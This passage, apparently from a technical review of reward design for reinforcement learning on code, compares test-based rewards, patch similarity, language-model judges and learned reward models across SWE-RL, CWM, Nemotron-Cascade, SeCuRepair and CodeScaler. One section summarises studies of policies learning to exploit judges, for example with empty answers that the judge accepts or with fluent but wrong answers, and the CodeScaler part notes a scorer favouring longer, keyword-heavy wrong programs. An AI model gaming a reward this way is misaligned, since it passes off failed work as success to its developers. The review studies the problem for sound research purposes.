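The same arithmetic could explain why execution-free rewards are useful on easy tasks, where most programs pass. Similarity should also be a better guide there, because Nogueira and colleagues found that models' answers to easy problems tend to be closer to the reference solutions. But Ouyang and colleagues didn't measure how well any of the rewards separates correct from incorrect programs in each set, so this part of the explanation is untested.

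The change of winner from easy to medium to hard tasks is weak evidence that difficulty matters, because chance could produce a similar pattern. The comparison covers five single rewards and six mixtures, each trained once on each set of tasks. If all eleven were equally good, the same one would come first on all three sets by chance only once in 121 times. The LiveCodeBench winners are also only 1.8 points apart, which is less than the change from adding a format reward to tests.

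Faulty tests may also make Pylint look better on hard tasks. AceCode's tests come from a language model, and the Qwen team found many more poor-quality tasks among those its model never solved. If the same is true of AceCode, the test reward on the hard set would sometimes be wrong as well as sparse, and the advantages computed from it could push the policy in a bad direction. Pylint would avoid this problem because it doesn't use the tests. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the tests and the difficulty labels may be unreliable.

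Parts of the set-up could have had a similar effect. Task descriptions were limited to 200 tokens and answers to 256, and harder tasks are more likely to exceed both limits. A program that is cut off partway usually doesn't parse, so it fails the tests even if its algorithm is good. The paper's prompt template also specifies a script that reads its input with `input()` and prints the result, whereas AceCode's tests call a function by name. If Ouyang and colleagues used this template in training, a model that followed it could fail every test even with a correct algorithm, which would help explain why the test reward stayed so close to zero. However, the template may apply only to the contest problems.

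Pylint's score doesn't depend on the task, so a model can't learn the algorithm for a hard problem from it. The score can discourage errors such as undefined names, which would help if those errors cause many of the failures. Pylint may also do well because it leaves the model's existing abilities mostly intact. DiffuCoder's results favour this second explanation, at least on HumanEval and LiveCodeBench, where Pylint beats the format reward by less than 2 points.

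Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether the sparse signal was the problem. During training, they revealed 25%, 50% or 75% of the reference solution to DiffuCoder and let it fill in the rest. They revealed either the beginning of the solution, random tokens, or complete pieces of the syntax tree. These hints should make the tests easier to pass and so give the test reward more variation. The model got no hints on the benchmarks.

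With the test reward, eight of the nine hint settings raised the HumanEval score, and seven raised the LiveCodeBench score. Revealing the first half of the solution raised the HumanEval score from 53.9% to 68.9%, higher than the score with Pylint and no hints. Revealing a random quarter raised the LiveCodeBench score from 14.9% to 16.3%. The best LiveCodeBench score with Pylint was 16.5%, when the model saw half of the syntax tree. With suitable hints, tests did about as well as Pylint even on hard tasks. This supports the idea that the test reward had failed mainly because it was sparse, although the hints may also have helped by keeping the rollouts close to working programs.

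Giving more hints did not always help. With Pylint as the reward, revealing 75% of the tokens at random cut DiffuCoder's HumanEval score to 32.1% and its MBPP score to 31.9%, but its LiveCodeBench score was slightly higher than without hints. Hints also require a reference solution for every task, which removes one of Pylint's advantages over similarity.

Xie and colleagues dealt with sparse test rewards differently when they trained Dream-Coder. They kept only tasks with at least five tests and dropped those that a similar-sized model solved in all eight attempts. During training, they replaced rollouts with zero advantage with copies of more informative ones from the same batch. This makes better use of the successes the policy already finds, but unlike hints, it can't produce a success on a task where every rollout fails.

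## Patch similarity as a training reward: SWE-RL

A similarity reward can rank the rollouts for a task even when all of them fail its tests. This makes it attractive for training models to repair real software, where most early attempts fail. It also avoids test runs, each of which needs a working copy of the project. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, February 2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter model to write patches that resemble the ones developers had written. The researchers, at Meta, describe it as the first system to apply reinforcement learning at scale to real software engineering.

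### Merged pull requests as training data

On GitHub, a developer proposes changes to a project by opening a pull request, a set of edits that the maintainers review and, if they accept them, merge into the project. A merged pull request that fixes a reported issue comes with a description of the problem, the code before the fix, and the accepted patch, which SWE-RL uses as the reference solution.

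Scoring by patch similarity requires no tests or container, so almost any project with a public history can supply training tasks. It also covers changes that tests would miss. The SWE-RL documentation, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *SWE-RL* (2025), gives an example in which the reference patch adds type hints to a function that sorts a list. The function returns the same results before and after, so a test of its output can't show whether the model made the change.

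During training, the model reads the issue and the code, writes out its reasoning, and then gives its edits. Each edit names a file, a passage to find and the text to put in its place. The reward is:

- −1 if the answer is malformed
- otherwise, the similarity between the model's patch and the merged patch, from 0 to 1

GRPO then compares the rollouts for the same issue. According to the documentation, the similarity covers only the changes, not the whole files, so returning the buggy code almost unchanged doesn't score well.

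### How SequenceMatcher scores a patch

The similarity comes from SequenceMatcher, a tool in Python's standard library. It finds the longest run of characters that the two texts share, then searches the text to the left and right of that run in the same way until nothing more matches. The documentation for Python's *difflib* gives the score as

similarity = 2 × M / T

where M is the number of matched characters and T is the combined length of the two texts.

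Suppose a function should add two numbers, and the merged patch contains the line `return a + b`. These are the scores for five lines a model might write, comparing that line alone:

| Model's line | Matched characters | Combined length | Similarity | Correct? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `return a + b` | 12 | 24 | 1.00 | yes |
| `return a - b` | 11 | 24 | 0.92 | no |
| `return b + a` | 10 | 24 | 0.83 | yes |
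| `return a` | 8 | 20 | 0.80 | no |
| `return sum((a, b))` | 10 | 30 | 0.67 | yes |

For `return a - b`, SequenceMatcher matches the nine characters before the operator and the two after it, so the score is 22/24. For `return sum((a, b))`, it matches `return` and the space after it, then `b` and the space before it, and finally `a`. These ten characters give a score of 20/30.

Across these five hand-picked lines, the AUC is 0.50, no better than random scoring. If a GRPO group contained five copies of `return a - b` and five of `return sum((a, b))`, every wrong program would get an advantage of +1 and every correct one −1. As with BLEU, a small mistake that breaks the program lowers the score even less in a longer patch.

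Padding can raise a reward based on Pylint, but it doesn't raise this one, because text that matches nothing increases T. However, this reward can still favor guesses that would be bad additions to a program that has to work. Suppose a patch and its reference are each 100 characters long and 60 characters match, for a score of 0.60. If the model adds a 20-character line that has a 40% chance of being in the reference, the expected number of matching characters rises by 8, and the expected score rises to 2 × 68/220, or 0.62. In general, adding a line raises the expected score if its chance of matching is more than half the current score.

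A reward based on SequenceMatcher can change when the two texts are swapped. Python's documentation gives the example of "tide" and "diet", which score 0.25 in one order and 0.5 in the other. In sequences of 200 items or more, SequenceMatcher also by default treats an item as junk if its repeats make up more than 1% of the sequence. In a long patch compared character by character, that includes the space and most common letters, so the score can be misleading unless the developer turns this setting off.

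### Results in 2025

The trained model, Llama3-SWE-RL-70B, started from a version of Meta's Llama 3. *SWE-RL* reports that it solved 41.0% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. Its developers believed this was the best result at the time for a model with fewer than 100 billion parameters. The score is low by later standards (the much smaller model in the Dockerless experiments started at 60.6%). The benchmark also has the flaws that OpenAI found.

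The researchers also tested repair alone by giving each model the files that needed changing and taking one patch per issue. The original Llama model solved 5.4% of the issues, a version trained with supervised fine-tuning solved 29.6%, and the SWE-RL model solved 34.8%. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example answers token by token, without a reward.

Reinforcement learning on software issues also improved the model's results in five other areas: writing functions, using libraries, reasoning about code, mathematics, and general language understanding. The fine-tuned model, by contrast, got worse on average in these areas.

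In an ablation, the researchers replaced the similarity score with an exact-match reward, which a patch earned only if it was identical to the merged one. This reward stayed near zero throughout training. Identical patches are so rare that most groups contain none, which leaves GRPO nothing to learn from except formatting. The ablation shows that partial credit for resemblance helps, but exact match is a weak baseline, and the ablation doesn't compare similarity with running the tests.

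### How much of the gain is format

Before training, Llama formatted only 61 of its 500 answers (12.2%) correctly in the repair tests. Of those 61, 27 solved the issue, which is 44% of the correctly formatted answers and 5.4% of all answers. If the model had kept the 44% rate while formatting every answer correctly, it would have beaten the trained model's 34.8%. This comparison is too generous to the original model, because it probably managed the format more often on easier issues. Still, much of the rise from 5.4% to 34.8% could have come from learning to format edits correctly.

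At first, the reward strongly favors well-formed answers, which always score at least 1 point more than malformed ones. If only one of ten rollouts is well formed, its GRPO advantage is +3 whether its similarity is 0.1 or 0.9.

The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is fairer, because the example answers also teach the model the format. The SWE-RL model leads by 5.2 points, or 26 issues. If the two scores varied independently, the standard error of that difference would be about 3 points, so the lead is encouraging but not decisive. Both methods train the model towards known solutions, but with reinforcement learning the model works out its own reasoning and is rewarded for the patch it produces. That may be why it kept its other abilities better.

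Better formatting may also have helped on the other benchmarks, since many of them mark an answer wrong if they can't extract it. Random rewards improved Qwen's mathematics model, but a similar effect is less likely here because Llama models gained little or nothing from such rewards.

### Tests chose the final patch

The 41.0% result relied on running code, although training did not. The researchers sampled 500 patches for each issue using a pipeline called Agentless Mini. The model first identifies which files to change, then the pipeline puts their full contents in the prompt and samples patches. The model also writes tests meant to reproduce the issue. The pipeline runs these tests and existing tests from the project on the patches, and uses the results to choose one patch.

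A table in *Satori-SWE* (Zeng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the model's results for different numbers of samples:

| Patches sampled per issue | Issues solved |
| --- | --- |
| 80 | 37.0% |
| 160 | 40.0% |
| 500 | 41.0% |

Going from 80 samples to 500 added 4 points. The 34.8% from the repair tests is a better measure of what the model learned from the reward, although the model didn't have to find the right files in those tests.

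The SWE-RL paper acknowledges that its reward compares text rather than meaning, so it may discourage the model from exploring different solutions that work equally well. `return sum((a, b))` is a small example of such a solution. As with other similarity scores, the problem is probably worse on harder issues.

The reward is easier to reuse than the 41.0% result is to reproduce. Meta released the code for the similarity score, but the March 2025 copy on Ecosyste.ms includes a warning that this cleaned-up version may not match what the researchers used internally. At that point, the release also lacked the parts that generate and run the tests.

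### String matching against a reward model

In May 2025, Zeng, Shen and colleagues compared the SWE-RL reward directly with a learned scorer. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a smaller model already specialised in code. They first fine-tuned it on 1,470 issues with worked solutions, then fine-tuned a fresh copy on another 1,470 to improve on earlier patches included in its prompt. They then ran reinforcement learning on about 22,000 more issues.

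Their reward model takes an issue, the file to be changed and a proposed patch, and estimates whether the patch resolves the issue. It was trained on 56,797 patches for 1,889 issues, with each patch labeled as a success or failure. Unlike string matching, it could therefore learn from many patches that look reasonable but don't work.

They trained one copy of the fine-tuned model on string matching, one on the reward model's score and one on both. The table shows how many of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified each model resolved, averaged over repeated trials.

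| Training | Issues resolved | Patches with correct syntax |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning only | 137.0 | 427 |
| String matching | 140.7 | 478 |
| Reward model | 171.0 | 404 |
| Both | 179.3 | 471 |

String matching made 51 more patches syntactically correct but resolved only about 4 more issues. The reward model resolved 34 more issues than fine-tuning alone, but 23 fewer patches had correct syntax. Zeng, Shen and colleagues conclude that string matching improves a model's syntax but not its reasoning, and that it may not be a reliable reward for software issues by itself.

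In the full system, a patch gets credit for string matching only if it has the right edit format, parses as Python and passes flake8, a static analyser. If the string-matching run kept these checks, much of the syntax gain could come from them rather than from resemblance to the reference.

The experiment may also understate the benefit of better syntax. In the study's main single-answer test, a model whose patch has a syntax error can try again up to five times. If the ablation used the same rule, retries would have corrected some of the patches that string matching fixed.

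Even so, this result is hard to reconcile with a strong reading of SWE-RL, because string matching raised the share of resolved issues by only 0.7 percentage points over the fine-tuned model it started from. The difference is most likely due to the starting models. Llama began with 12.2% of its answers in the right format, whereas 85% of the fine-tuned Qwen model's patches already had correct syntax, which left much less room for this kind of improvement. Scale may also matter, since Zeng, Shen and colleagues put SWE-RL's training data in the millions. The studies also used different base models and training algorithms.

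Neither result is reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, because the number of working patches went up in both. In the Qwen experiment, training on the similarity reward mostly stopped improving the model. But training on both rewards resolved about 8 more issues than training on the reward model alone, and it removed most of the syntax errors.

The final Satori-SWE model solved 41.6% of the issues with 50 samples each, about the same as the SWE-RL model with 500. It also used tests, together with the reward model, to choose the final patch. With ten samples, finding a patch took 92.8 seconds per issue using tests to choose it, but 18.1 seconds using the reward model.

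### Meta's later rewards

Meta kept the similarity score in its next system but gave it a much smaller role. *CWM* (2025) describes the Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model that works as an agent, running commands and editing files over as many as 128 turns. Its reward for software issues puts the tests first:

| Outcome | Reward |
| --- | --- |
| All hidden tests pass | 1 |
| A test fails, similarity above 0.5 | 0 |
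| A test fails, similarity 0.5 or lower | −1 |

This removes the worst errors in the addition example. A correct `return sum((a, b))` now gets 1 if it passes the tests, and `return a - b` gets 0. A patch that fails the tests can't score higher than one that passes, however closely it resembles the reference.

The developers replaced the continuous score with a threshold to make training more stable and avoid rewarding patches that barely resemble the merged one. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which reused the text-similarity reward, also reports better results after setting scores below 0.5 to zero. The threshold doesn't separate correct near-copies from incorrect ones, since all five lines in the addition example score above 0.5. It mainly separates attempts that edit roughly the right code from those that don't.

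That distinction matters most on hard issues. Of the 12,600 issues in the Code World Model's training set, the starting model had failed 5,700 on every attempt, with at least 32 attempts per issue. With tests alone, groups of rollouts on these issues would usually provide no training signal. Suppose ten rollouts all fail, but three have a similarity above 0.5. The rewards are three 0s and seven −1s, with a mean of −0.7. The Code World Model's version of GRPO subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so, leaving aside an adjustment for length, the three closer patches get +0.7 and the others −0.3. On an issue that the policy always solves, the similarity score doesn't affect the reward.

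*CWM* reports that in early ablations the similarity term helped the model locate bugs more precisely and learn from issues it couldn't yet solve, but it gives no figures for this. The developers also showed the model the hidden tests for the 5,700 hardest issues at first, which raised its success rate on them from zero to about 30%. Part of the benefit on hard issues may therefore have come from these hints.

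The next project led by SWE-RL's first author, Yuxiang Wei, dropped similarity from the reward. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, had one model create bugs and repair them. To create a bug, the model explores a working project, finds out how to run the tests, breaks some of the code, and weakens the tests so they no longer detect the bug. To repair it, the model is given the tests that were removed in the weakening step and has to make them pass. The repair reward is +1 if all tests pass and −1 otherwise.

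Wei, Sun and colleagues dealt with sparse rewards through the choice of tasks. They did not add a similarity score, although this would have been easy with the original, working code as the reference solution. If s is the share of repair attempts that succeed, the reward for creating a valid bug is 1 − 1.8s when some attempts succeed and others fail, and −0.8 when all succeed or all fail. A bug that the model repairs once in ten attempts therefore gets 0.82, while one that it never repairs gets −0.8, even though the two may be almost equally hard. A simpler reward that checked only whether the bug was valid worked almost as well, perhaps because a handful of attempts gives a noisy estimate of s.

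Self-play raised the success rate of the Code World Model, taken before its final round of reinforcement learning, by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 points on SWE-bench Pro. The self-play model stayed ahead of a second model trained in the same environments on issues and tests that people wrote or curated. Wei, Sun and colleagues didn't try adding similarity to the repair reward, so their results don't show whether it would have helped. They also gave up SWE-RL's main practical advantage, because every project now needs a container that can run its tests.

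## A language model as judge of patch similarity: Nemotron-Cascade

String matching undervalues a correct patch that is worded differently from the reference. A language model that compares the two patches may detect that they fix the same problem. In December 2025, NVIDIA used a language model as such a judge to train Nemotron-Cascade, a family of models with 8 or 14 billion parameters. *Nemotron-Cascade* describes a series of reinforcement learning stages, each on a different kind of task, ending with software repair.

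The contest-programming stage rewarded programs that passed tests. For software repair, the developers wanted a reward that didn't require running code, because managing many containers had limited earlier projects to about 10,000 distinct tasks.

### How the judge scores a patch

The judge is Kimi-Dev-72B, a 72-billion-parameter coding model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its prompt contains the issue, the relevant files, the reference patch and the new patch. The developers call the score "semantic similarity", but they ask the judge whether the new patch resolves the issue. Their instructions are to compare the two patches, which don't have to be the same. The judge answers YES or NO, and the reward is the probability it gives to YES.

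Three rules override the judge:

| Patch | Reward | What the rule prevents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matches the reference exactly | 1 | the judge doubting a correct patch |
| Leaves the code unchanged | 0 | credit for doing nothing |
| Can't be parsed | −1 | credit for a good idea in an unusable patch |
| Anything else | probability of YES | – |

The first rule corrects a possible judging error more than it closes a shortcut. The second matters because unchanged code can look reasonable, and the judge might miss that the bug is still there. GRPO can turn a reward of 0 into a strong penalty. If nine failed attempts each get 0.05 and a tenth gets 0 for changing nothing, the nine each get an advantage of +0.33 and the tenth gets −3.

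### Agreement with tests on fixed patches

Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, measured how often judges of this kind agree with tests. They took 200 patches that a coding agent had written for SWE-bench Verified, half of them correct, and asked two Claude models whether each patch was equivalent to the reference. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the test results.

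| Method | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One call, with the issue and both patches | 80.0 | 86.0 |
| One call, with the changed files as well | 82.0 | 87.5 |
| Agent that can search the project | 84.5 | 87.0 |
| The same agent, with a reasoning template | 91.5 | 93.0 |

SWE-RL's text similarity classified 73% of the patches correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing, but that used the cut-off that worked best on these same patches. NVIDIA's judge works like the method in the second row, but Ugare and Chandra didn't test Kimi-Dev-72B. They also measured accuracy across different issues, whereas in GRPO the judge has to rank several patches for the same issue.

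In one of their examples, two patches for the web framework Django try to print the last two digits of a year. One uses `format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]` and the other uses `'%02d' % (self.data.year % 100)`. Both would work with Python's built-in `format`, but the module being patched defines its own `format` function, which expects a date, so the first patch crashes. A judge that reasoned freely assumed `format` was the built-in function and called the patches equivalent.

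The reasoning template makes the agent trace what each test would do before giving a verdict, which led it to find Django's function. The agent still sometimes failed to follow the code far enough, guessed what an outside library does from a function's name, or dismissed a real difference as irrelevant.

Checking patches this thoroughly takes a lot of computation in training. NVIDIA's final runs scored 2,048 patches before every update, 16 for each of 128 issues. The Opus agent with the template averaged about 38 steps per patch, so it would need about 77,000 steps for a single update.

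### The judge against text similarity in training

NVIDIA's developers compared the two rewards by training copies of an intermediate 14-billion-parameter model. The text-similarity runs used the same special rules. The developers also tried a version of each reward that set scores below 0.5 to zero.

The Nemotron-Cascade paper tests each model on SWE-bench Verified with prompts that contain either exactly the files that needed changing or the four files that an automatic search ranked highest. Each cell in the table gives the average percentage of issues resolved over four runs, then the percentage resolved in at least one of the four.

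| Reward in training | Right files supplied | Retrieved files |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 41.7 / 55.8 | 38.8 / 54.4 |
| Text similarity | 42.6 / 57.0 | 41.2 / 54.0 |
| Text similarity, low scores zeroed | 42.8 / 58.0 | 41.6 / 55.2 |
| Judge | 43.0 / 58.6 | 42.3 / 56.4 |
| Judge, low scores zeroed | 42.9 / 57.0 | 42.1 / 56.8 |

Without zeroing, the judge led text similarity by 0.4 points with the right files and 1.1 points with retrieved files, or about 2 and 5 issues out of 500. Text similarity alone achieved roughly 70% of the judge's gain in both tests.

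These leads are too small to separate from noise. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents on the same benchmark ten times each. Scores from identical set-ups had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. In NVIDIA's results, the gap between the two numbers in each cell depends on how often a model solves an issue in one run and fails it in another, and it suggests a similar standard deviation of 0.9 to 1.8 points.

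If the standard deviation is 1.5 points, the difference between two four-run averages has a standard error of 1.5 × √(1/4 + 1/4), or about 1.1 points. The judge's lead is no larger than that in either test. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that reliably detecting a 1-point difference takes about 36 runs per system. By the same formula, detecting a 0.4-point difference would take more than 200.

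The paper gives results for only one trained model per reward, so more test runs would not show how much the result depends on chance in training. In another experiment, the developers kept the judge and varied only the maximum length of the training prompts. Scores ranged from 42.8% to 44.1% with the right files and from 41.5% to 42.7% with retrieved files. Both ranges are wider than the judge's lead over text similarity.

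There is some evidence that the judge has a small advantage. With or without zeroing, it beats text similarity in seven of the eight comparisons in the table. But these comparisons share models and test runs, so the seven wins are weaker evidence than they would be if they were independent.

The improvement over the starting model is more convincing, at least with retrieved files, where scores rose 2.4 points after training with text similarity and 3.5 after training with the judge. Some of this gain probably came from the training prompts, many of which mixed irrelevant files with the right ones. The starting model scored 2.9 points lower with retrieved files than with the right ones, and training with the judge cut that gap to 0.7. The model had apparently learned to cope with long prompts and distracting files, which it could have learned with either reward.

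The reward model that Zeng, Shen and colleagues trained on labelled patches beat string matching by much more, about 30 issues out of 500. NVIDIA's developers used Kimi-Dev-72B as it was and left the training of a reward model to future work.

### Low scores on hard tasks

Setting low text-similarity scores to zero raised the average results by 0.2 and 0.4 points, while doing the same with the judge's scores lowered them by 0.1 and 0.2. The developers conclude that text similarity is unreliable below 0.5, but that the judge's low scores are still informative. All four changes are well within the noise, so they are only weak evidence for this conclusion.

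The explanation is plausible, though. Suppose all the patches for an issue have text similarities between 0.2 and 0.4. The differences may come from variable names or standard phrases, but GRPO would still favour the patches with the highest scores. If all the scores are set to zero, the patches tie and the group has no effect. A judge, by contrast, might give 0.3 to a patch that changes the right function but misses a case, and 0.02 to one that changes the wrong function. Setting both scores to zero would remove a useful distinction.

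However, a cut-off of 0.5 means different things for the two rewards. A correct patch can easily share less than half its text with the reference, whereas if the judge's probabilities are accurate, a score below 0.5 means the patch is probably wrong. The paper doesn't report how many patches fell below each cut-off.

Low text scores were probably common in this experiment because the developers had also used text similarity to select the training tasks. For three of the four data sources, DeepSeek-R1, a larger model, wrote eight patches per issue. If at least four patches had a similarity above 0.5, the developers used the issue for supervised fine-tuning. They used the other issues from these sources for reinforcement learning if at least one patch scored above zero.

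This method treats an issue as hard if DeepSeek's patches don't resemble the reference. An issue with several good solutions could therefore count as hard even if DeepSeek solved it every time. Text similarity would penalise correct patches on such issues, while a good judge would not, so selecting issues this way probably favours the judge. The fine-tuning data also favoured patches that resembled the reference, so the starting model may already have learned much of what it could learn from text similarity.

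### Final results and the 2026 successor

The developers chose the judge, without zeroing, for the final models. These are the average results on SWE-bench Verified before and after the software-repair stage:

| Model | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 billion parameters | 39.6% | 43.1% |
| 8 billion, always reasons before answering | 33.3% | 38.5% |
| 8 billion, can also answer directly | 31.6% | 37.2% |

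The gains of 3.5 to 5.6 points are more than three standard errors, and results in mathematics and contest programming barely changed. Tests measured the improvement, so the judge wasn't just approving more bad patches. But the developers didn't also train these final models with text similarity or real tests as the reward, so the gains don't show how much the judge added.

The final scores come from a single patch per issue. The 14-billion-parameter model resolved 53.8% of issues when the developers sampled 32 patches for each and used tests to help choose one.

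NVIDIA used a judge again for *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (March 2026). OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B scored the patches because most training tasks had no environment for running tests. This stage raised the new model's result from 41.9% to 44.3% in a similar set-up. When the model worked as an agent, its result rose from 49.8% to 50.8%, about one standard error. The developers then trained the agent by running tests on a different set of tasks that had working environments.

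They also stopped learning from any issue where none of the 16 patches scored above 0.5, because such issues had made training less stable and less effective. The paper gives no figures for this change, which is hard to reconcile with the 2025 conclusion that a judge's low scores are useful. Zeroing scores below 0.5, which had brought no benefit in 2025, also removes an issue from training if all its patches parse and score below 0.5.

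GRPO's scaling may explain the instability, because it turns tiny differences in score into full-sized advantages even when all the patches are probably wrong. NVIDIA therefore ended up ignoring the judge on the hardest issues. A graded reward was supposed to help most there, since tests give every patch the same 0. The hardest tasks were still a problem when tests provided the reward. When preparing tasks for the agent stage, NVIDIA discarded 90% of those that an earlier version of the model had failed in all 16 attempts.

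### Mixed similarity for security repairs

Datasets of real security flaws rarely include a working build or tests. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SeCuRepair*, trained a model to repair flaws in C and C++ code and decided against both text similarity and a language-model judge. They argue that text similarity penalises valid fixes with different wording, and they cite earlier research in which language models often couldn't tell a vulnerable function from its repaired version. Their reward averages four comparisons with the reference:

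reward = (BLEU + AST match + data-flow match + control-flow match) / 4

A patch that doesn't parse gets 0. The first three parts also appear in CodeBLEU. The control-flow match compares graphs that show which statements can run after which. Comparing such graphs exactly would take too long, so the software labels each statement, repeatedly combines its label with those of its neighbours, and compares how often each combination occurs in the two programs.

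This helps when a fix adds a safety check. In one example, the reference tests `descr->fields == nullptr` before using a pointer, and the trained model's patch tests `!descr->fields`. The wording differs, but both add the same branch.

Like CodeBLEU, the reward can still be high when a patch uses the wrong operator. If a 50-token patch has `<` where the reference has `<=`, BLEU falls to 0.95, but the other three parts may stay at 1. The patch then gets a reward of 0.99, even if the error leaves the vulnerability exploitable.

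Yang and colleagues report that the full reward raised CodeBLEU by a relative 7.67% compared with a reward based on BLEU alone. But the full reward includes three of CodeBLEU's four parts, so CodeBLEU would probably rise even if no more patches worked. The researchers didn't run any tests.

The researchers asked four people with experience in software security to rate 309 patches by how closely their behaviour matched the reference. The raters gave at least 3 out of 5, which the researchers count as a workable draft, to 58% of the trained model's patches and 50% of GPT-4o's. Although the trained model's CodeBLEU was a third higher than GPT-4o's on the dataset these patches came from, only 55 of its patches scored 4 or 5, meaning correct or nearly correct, compared with 50 of GPT-4o's.

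### How models exploit a judge

A judge that agrees well with tests on fixed patches may still have weaknesses that a model can find during training. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied this using mathematics problems and judges that compare an answer with a reference. Some of these judges accept certain answers that contain no solution. The model they trained rarely produced such answers on its own, so they added examples to its fine-tuning data before training it with the judge as the only reward.

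The model learned to exploit the judge in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems and in none of the 12 runs on easy ones. On a hard problem, an empty answer that the judge accepts may be the only rewarded answer in its group, so GRPO gives it a large advantage. Its advantage is small on an easy problem because most genuine attempts also earn the reward. The model didn't exploit the judge in control runs without the added examples.

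A judge's accuracy on fixed answers poorly predicted its risk of being exploited. Of two related judges, the more accurate one was exploited in all three runs on hard problems, and the other in only one. The best predictor was how often the model produced a particular kind of empty answer, multiplied by how often the judge accepted it.

NVIDIA intended its repair tasks to be hard, which makes exploitation more likely. The rules for unparsable and unchanged patches should block the emptiest answers, but they can't stop a plausible patch with a hidden fault, like the one for Django. Judges have also accepted fluent but wrong answers in mathematics. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained models with judges that had no reference, and the judges accepted more and more answers while accuracy stayed flat or fell.

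A judge should be more reliable when it has something to compare an answer with. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a judge without a reference had a false-positive rate of 71.9%, which fell to 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer first. A larger scorer may also be harder to exploit. When NVIDIA trained chat models on human preferences, answers grew longer and longer with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, but their length was much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

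Judges can also do harm by rejecting correct answers. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that the judging errors that trained models generalise are systematic rejections of correct answers. If a judge regularly rejected correct patches that took an unusual approach, the model could learn to avoid that approach on other issues too, much as it might if rewarded for text similarity.

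## A learned reward model for contest programming: CodeScaler

NVIDIA's judges were existing language models, and they needed a reference patch for every issue. A scorer trained on correct and incorrect programs can work from the task and the program alone. *CodeScaler* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes such a reward model for contest problems, which ask for a short program that reads an input and prints an answer. The model learned from test results, but policies trained only on its scores solved more problems on average than policies trained on the tests themselves.

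### Learning to prefer correct programs

The researchers first trained a policy, Qwen3-8B-Base, with GRPO and unit tests on DeepCoder, a collection of 24,000 contest problems with verified tests. The policy wrote eight programs for each problem, and the researchers kept those from steps 100 to 250 of the run. They paired programs that passed every test with programs for the same problem that failed at least one, which gave 52,574 pairs. Because the programs come from a policy in training, they should resemble those the scorer will score when it is used to train another policy.

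A policy might also earn a high score by writing good code for the wrong problem. To prevent this, the researchers expanded the data by about 30% with pairs whose worse program solves a different problem. On test data that included such mismatches, the added pairs raised the scorer's AUC from 0.911 to 0.990.

CodeScaler started as SkyworkRM, a general-purpose reward model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained it further with the Bradley-Terry loss, based on a 1952 method for ranking things from paired comparisons. If the passing program scores a and the failing one scores b, the model's predicted probability that the passing program is better is

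P = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

and the loss is −ln P. With equal scores, P is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the passing program is 2 points ahead, the loss is 0.13, and if it is 2 points behind, the loss is 2.13. Training reduces the average loss, so it mostly corrects pairs that the model ranks wrongly.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 5 points to the score of every program for a problem would leave the loss unchanged, so a score of 0 has no fixed meaning.

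### Why invalid code must score lowest

Code that doesn't parse always fails its tests, but a neural network may give a high score to a plausible program with a missing bracket. CodeScaler's training software therefore checks that each answer contains exactly one block of code and that a parser can turn it into an AST. The reward is:

- 0 if the answer fails either check
- otherwise ln(1 + e^z), where z is the model's raw score

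The transformation is needed because raw scores can be negative, while a program that doesn't parse gets 0. At the start of one training run, 32.2% of rollouts had raw scores below 0. Suppose nine wrong but valid programs each have a raw score of −2, and a tenth program doesn't parse. With raw scores, GRPO would give the broken program an advantage of +3 and the others −0.33. The transformation turns each −2 into 0.13, so the broken program gets −3 and the others get +0.33.

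High scores barely change (11 stays at 11.00), while all negative scores end up between 0 and 0.69. If three programs have raw scores of 10, −2 and −8, their rewards are about 10, 0.13 and 0.0003, so GRPO treats the two poor programs almost alike. Code for the wrong problem had an average raw score of about −15, so its reward is almost the same as that of broken code. But if every program in a group is poor, GRPO still divides by the standard deviation, which magnifies the small differences again.

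After an early rise, the share of invalid answers fell from 30–37% to about 7% for an 8-billion-parameter policy and 1.3% for a 14-billion-parameter one.

### Agreement on recorded programs

Zhu and colleagues compared CodeScaler's scores with test results on recorded rollouts from Qwen3-8B-Base. The AUC was 0.879. Correct programs averaged a raw score of 10.94 and incorrect ones 3.77. The highest-scoring program in a group was correct 79.8% of the time.

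These figures probably overstate how well CodeScaler would judge unfamiliar programs, because its training pairs came from the same policy working on the same problems. The 79.8% is also hard to interpret without knowing how often a random choice would have been correct. The paper calls the scores "well-calibrated", but none of these figures measures calibration, which the SWE-RM paper describes as important for training.

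Incorrect programs that scored highest in their group had code that was on average 28% longer and contained 37% more algorithmic keywords than the code of correct programs that scored highest. Correct programs that scored lowest came in answers half as long as the answers containing incorrect programs that scored lowest.

One problem gives a row of black and white balls and asks how many swaps of adjacent balls it takes to move all the black balls to the right. A short, correct program goes through the row from left to right and, for each white ball, adds the number of black balls already seen. It scored 3.97. A wrong program goes from right to left, which counts the swaps needed to move the black balls to the left. It is more than twice as long, with a comment on nearly every step, and it scored 7.53.

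### Training results

The researchers then trained new policies with 8 and 14 billion parameters on the DeepCoder problems, using either the tests or CodeScaler's score as the reward. The table gives the average percentage of correct attempts, with eight attempts per problem.

| Policy and reward | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests | MBPP | Codeforces | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8B, before training | 13.75 | 19.03 | 61.70 | 5.35 | 24.96 |
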